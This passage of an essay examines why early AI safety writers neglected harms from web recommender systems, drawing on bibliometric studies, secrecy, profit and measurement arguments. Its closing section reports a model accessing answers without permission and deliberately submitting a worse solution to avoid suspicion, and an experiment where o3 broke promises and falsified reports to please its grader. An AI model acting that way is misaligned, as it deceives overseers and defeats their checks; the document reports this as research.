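In 2007, contact between the groups did not lead to interest in web systems, though it should have if separation had been the main cause of the lag. Norvig described one of Google's feedback loops at the Singularity Institute's conference, and nobody is known to have followed it up. The 2013 conversation had better results, since two of its participants, Amodei and Steinhardt, went on to co-write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The outcomes plausibly differed because Norvig was a visitor, while Amodei and Steinhardt knew machine learning and were also worried about advanced AI. The same was true of Russell and Krueger. People who belonged to both groups did much more to connect them than meetings between the groups did.

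Machine learning researchers neglected the early safety writers' main concern at least as thoroughly as those writers neglected web systems. When Krueger joined the University of Montreal in 2013, he expected that AI researchers either had good reasons not to worry about human extinction, were looking forward to it, or had not thought about it. Mostly they had not thought about it. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, attributed public concern to people who "read too much science fiction", though he has since become a leading advocate of reducing the risk. Their argument on the research group's mailing list ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

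Publication counts offer some independent evidence. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019. They found that AI safety research increased significantly from 2015. The number of papers on AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and much faster since 2010, but there were hardly any on AI policy until 2018.

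The 2015 date fits the rest of the record, but these counts are a poor measure of the lag. The search covered eleven topics, including fairness, reward hacking and "value alignment", but not recommendation, manipulation or polarization. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included decision trees and genetic algorithms. So much of what the search found was probably ordinary research on making software reliable and understandable.

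Juric and colleagues also warned that a considerable amount of interesting safety research never reached peer-reviewed journals. Some of it appeared only in blog posts and their comments, which made others more likely to reinvent the same ideas. This describes the tool AI debate well, since it took place in private emails and on a web forum. An engineer at Google who searched the academic literature on feedback loops would not have found that debate.

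Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured collaboration within and between the two fields. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields.

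The second number is weak evidence of a divide. When Roytburg and Miller randomly reassigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the figure was still 52.9 percent, because a few prolific people connect everyone in most scientific networks. Better evidence is that 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels. The divide is also far from complete, since 2,328 of the 4,564 authors had written on both subjects, according to the study's own keywords.

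Roytburg and Miller's data start in 2020, after the lag had largely ended. Their study compares safety researchers with ethicists, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison between safety researchers and the engineers who built web systems. The study makes it plausible that neighbouring groups can stay apart for years, but it doesn't show that such separation caused the lag.

### Secrecy, profit and thin evidence

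Secrecy explains only part of the lag. By 2015, engineers at Microsoft and Google had published papers on click prediction, feedback loops and misleading metrics, so anyone could read about the mechanism. But the companies withheld most of what they knew about the effects on people. The Wall Street Journal reported on Facebook's internal research in 2021, two years after Russell's book came out. Secrecy therefore left safety researchers with too little evidence for their argument, but it did not stop them from making it.

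Profit explains what the companies did better than it explains what the safety writers did. It accounts for why engineers corrected the faults that cost revenue and left others alone. Some critics apply it to the safety writers too. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the ethics behind much AI safety work "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". If AI stays under control, investors lose nothing, and if it destroys humanity, profits no longer matter. A company can therefore pay for research on extinction and look responsible while avoiding questions about the harm it is doing now.

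There was a possible conflict of interest in the 2000s too. Peter Thiel, a major donor to the Singularity Institute, had been Facebook's first outside investor. But Yudkowsky had excluded ordinary commercial software in 2001, three years before Facebook existed, so the money did not cause that decision, though it may have made it more comfortable to keep. Loi and colleagues show that long-term safety research suits the companies, but not that the companies are the reason for it.

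Measurement was a serious obstacle. By a common rule of thumb, a simple experiment with two groups needs about

16 / d²

people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. An effect of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group. The feed experiments have mostly found much smaller effects on feelings about political parties, and to detect one of 0.03 takes nearly 18,000 per group, or 36,000 altogether. Hardly anyone outside the companies could have run such a study in 2005. There was also less to find, because Facebook did not introduce its news feed until 2006.

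The difficulty of measuring the harms would have discouraged everyone, whatever they believed about superintelligence, so this explanation fits the AAAI panel as well as the Institute. But Sunstein, Pariser and Russell all wrote about personalization without good measurements. Poor evidence instead made the harms easy to set aside, as Rohin Shah did when he checked the links in Vendrov and Nixon's post.

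A theory from sociology helps explain why Facebook's experiment on mood caused an outcry in 2014 when its everyday ranking did not. *The rise and fall of social problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) models public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, parliaments and other arenas have a limited "carrying capacity", so problems compete for space, and those without sustained drama tend to lose their place. The experiment had a date, a known number of subjects and researchers to blame, all of which the daily ranking lacked.

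Hilgartner and Bosk's model may also explain why the press covered *Superintelligence* so widely, since a machine that kills everyone is a more dramatic story than a social media feed that makes people slightly angrier. It does not explain why the Institute chose its subject, because its founders made that choice when almost nobody was paying attention to them.

### Leaving it to others

Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2003 that he might dismiss socially powerful programs as "ordinary politics", which implies that they were somebody else's job. That belief was reasonable only if other people were doing the job, and in the 2000s those people were scattered. A few scholars criticized search engines and personalized news, while machine ethicists mostly discussed robots and medical dilemmas. Nobody was clearly responsible for dealing with a system that harmed its users while pleasing its owner.

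A division of labour did emerge later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used titles and abstracts to map 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, both of which began in 2018, and 1,780 papers on AI safety, mostly from 35 research groups and individual authors. Their categories for the ethics papers include polarization, damage to civic discourse and emotional over-reliance on AI. Those for the safety papers include reward hacking, sycophancy and attacks on models. Broadly, the ethicists studied how feeds affect society, while the safety researchers studied how objectives go wrong. A recommender that changes its users involves both problems, so both groups could easily overlook it.

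Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two literatures are becoming more alike, with safety papers moving towards the typical ethics paper more than the reverse. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound similar. If the convergence is real, the two fields increasingly share topics even though, as Roytburg and Miller found, their members still mostly work apart.

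### Is it happening again?

Chatbots are a test case for these explanations. People call them AI, safety researchers work for the companies that make them, and the theory now covers learned systems. If labels, separate institutions and missing theory caused the lag, researchers should be quick to study slow harms from chatbots.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI safety work has been slow to address addiction to chatbots and deskilling, which means losing abilities by handing tasks to AI. They searched for keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety, but only 10 dealt with effects on thinking and mental health. Two were about addiction and none was about deskilling. In a similar search of documents from seven model developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, they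 found that these subjects got far less attention than hate speech, false statements, illegal content and cyberattacks.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons. Companies work first on what the law requires and on what makes customers trust the product. Some harms are more "tangible" than others, since a toxic sentence is visible on the screen, whereas a loss of skill builds up over many conversations. Researchers prefer problems they can make quick progress on. And universities tend to follow the companies' agenda. Chalkidis and Søgaard say this list rests heavily on their own perception. Still, tangible harms also got attention first in the 2000s, when engineers caught bad search results quickly but took years to notice that people were learning to ignore ads.

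Their survey also complicates AlgorithmWatch's argument that companies prefer to talk about distant harms, because the developers' documents deal extensively with present-day ones such as discrimination and misinformation. Companies seem to neglect present harms that are hard to detect and might be expensive to fix, since fixing them could mean getting people to use the product less.

Keyword searches miss relevant papers, because a paper on models that manipulate vulnerable users, such as the one by Williams and colleagues, need not mention addiction or deskilling. Researchers in psychology and medicine also study these effects and would not usually publish at AI conferences, so again other people may be handling the problem. A small number of papers is a sign of neglect only if the harm is large, which is as uncertain for chatbots as it was for feeds.

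### The case for working on agents

Some people think the lag was justified. The Singularity Institute had one researcher in its early years, while Google and its competitors had thousands of engineers and lost money when their products annoyed people. Adding one person to work on superintelligence roughly doubled the Institute's effort, whereas another critic of ad ranking would have had little influence. Superintelligence could also do far more harm than ad ranking.

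Suppose that a year of research on advanced AI reduced the chance of everybody dying by one in ten million. With six billion people alive in 2001, that is

6,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 600 lives saved on average.

A year spent on ad rankings probably could not have done as much good. Later evidence also supports this view, because most of the measured effects of feeds are small.

Loi and colleagues object that such calculations get their force from counting practically infinite future generations, and that they give guesses false precision. The example above avoids the first objection because it counts only people who were alive, but the second still applies. If the true reduction was one in ten billion, the same year of work saved 0.6 lives on average, and nobody in 2001 could tell which figure was closer to the truth.

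The argument from scarcity has also weakened over time. Burden et al. counted hundreds of people in the field in 2023, and Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy alone has given $336 million to alignment research. A field of that size can assign some people to recommenders, though Burden et al. still consider it far too small for the task.

The strongest point in the defence is that agents of the kind the early writers feared now exist. They write and run code, work towards goals over many steps, and sometimes deceive the people they work for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model had accessed the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

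Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether training makes a model pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is difficult to test because a model that pursues its grader's approval usually behaves the same way as one that tries to do what its developers intend. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another on documents in which these preferences were swapped.

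Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish. The researchers ran this experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
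|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's behavior depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, showed a similar pattern. In tests of harmless coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and leadership. Its choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little, which suggests that training had not simply made it more obedient to everyone.

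This supports the early writers' fear that a capable system would pursue its own measure of success rather than what its makers wanted. But the versions tested came from a run without safety training, so they are not the o3 that the public used. Most of the tests involved coding, the increase was smaller and less certain in two of the four main test settings, and the researchers limit their claims to the narrow range of tasks they tried. The results do not show a model seeking power, resisting shutdown or improving itself. Nor do they show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

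The experiment is also a poor justification for ignoring web systems. Nobody programmed o3 to take its grader into account. The tendency developed while OpenAI trained the model on a score, much as YouTube's software came to favour lurid thumbnails when the company used clicks to measure success. Anyone studying click prediction in the 2000s would have been studying a much weaker form of the same problem. It is hard to say how useful that work would have been later, because a click predictor has no beliefs about the people or programs that score it, whereas o3's beliefs about its grader changed its behaviour.
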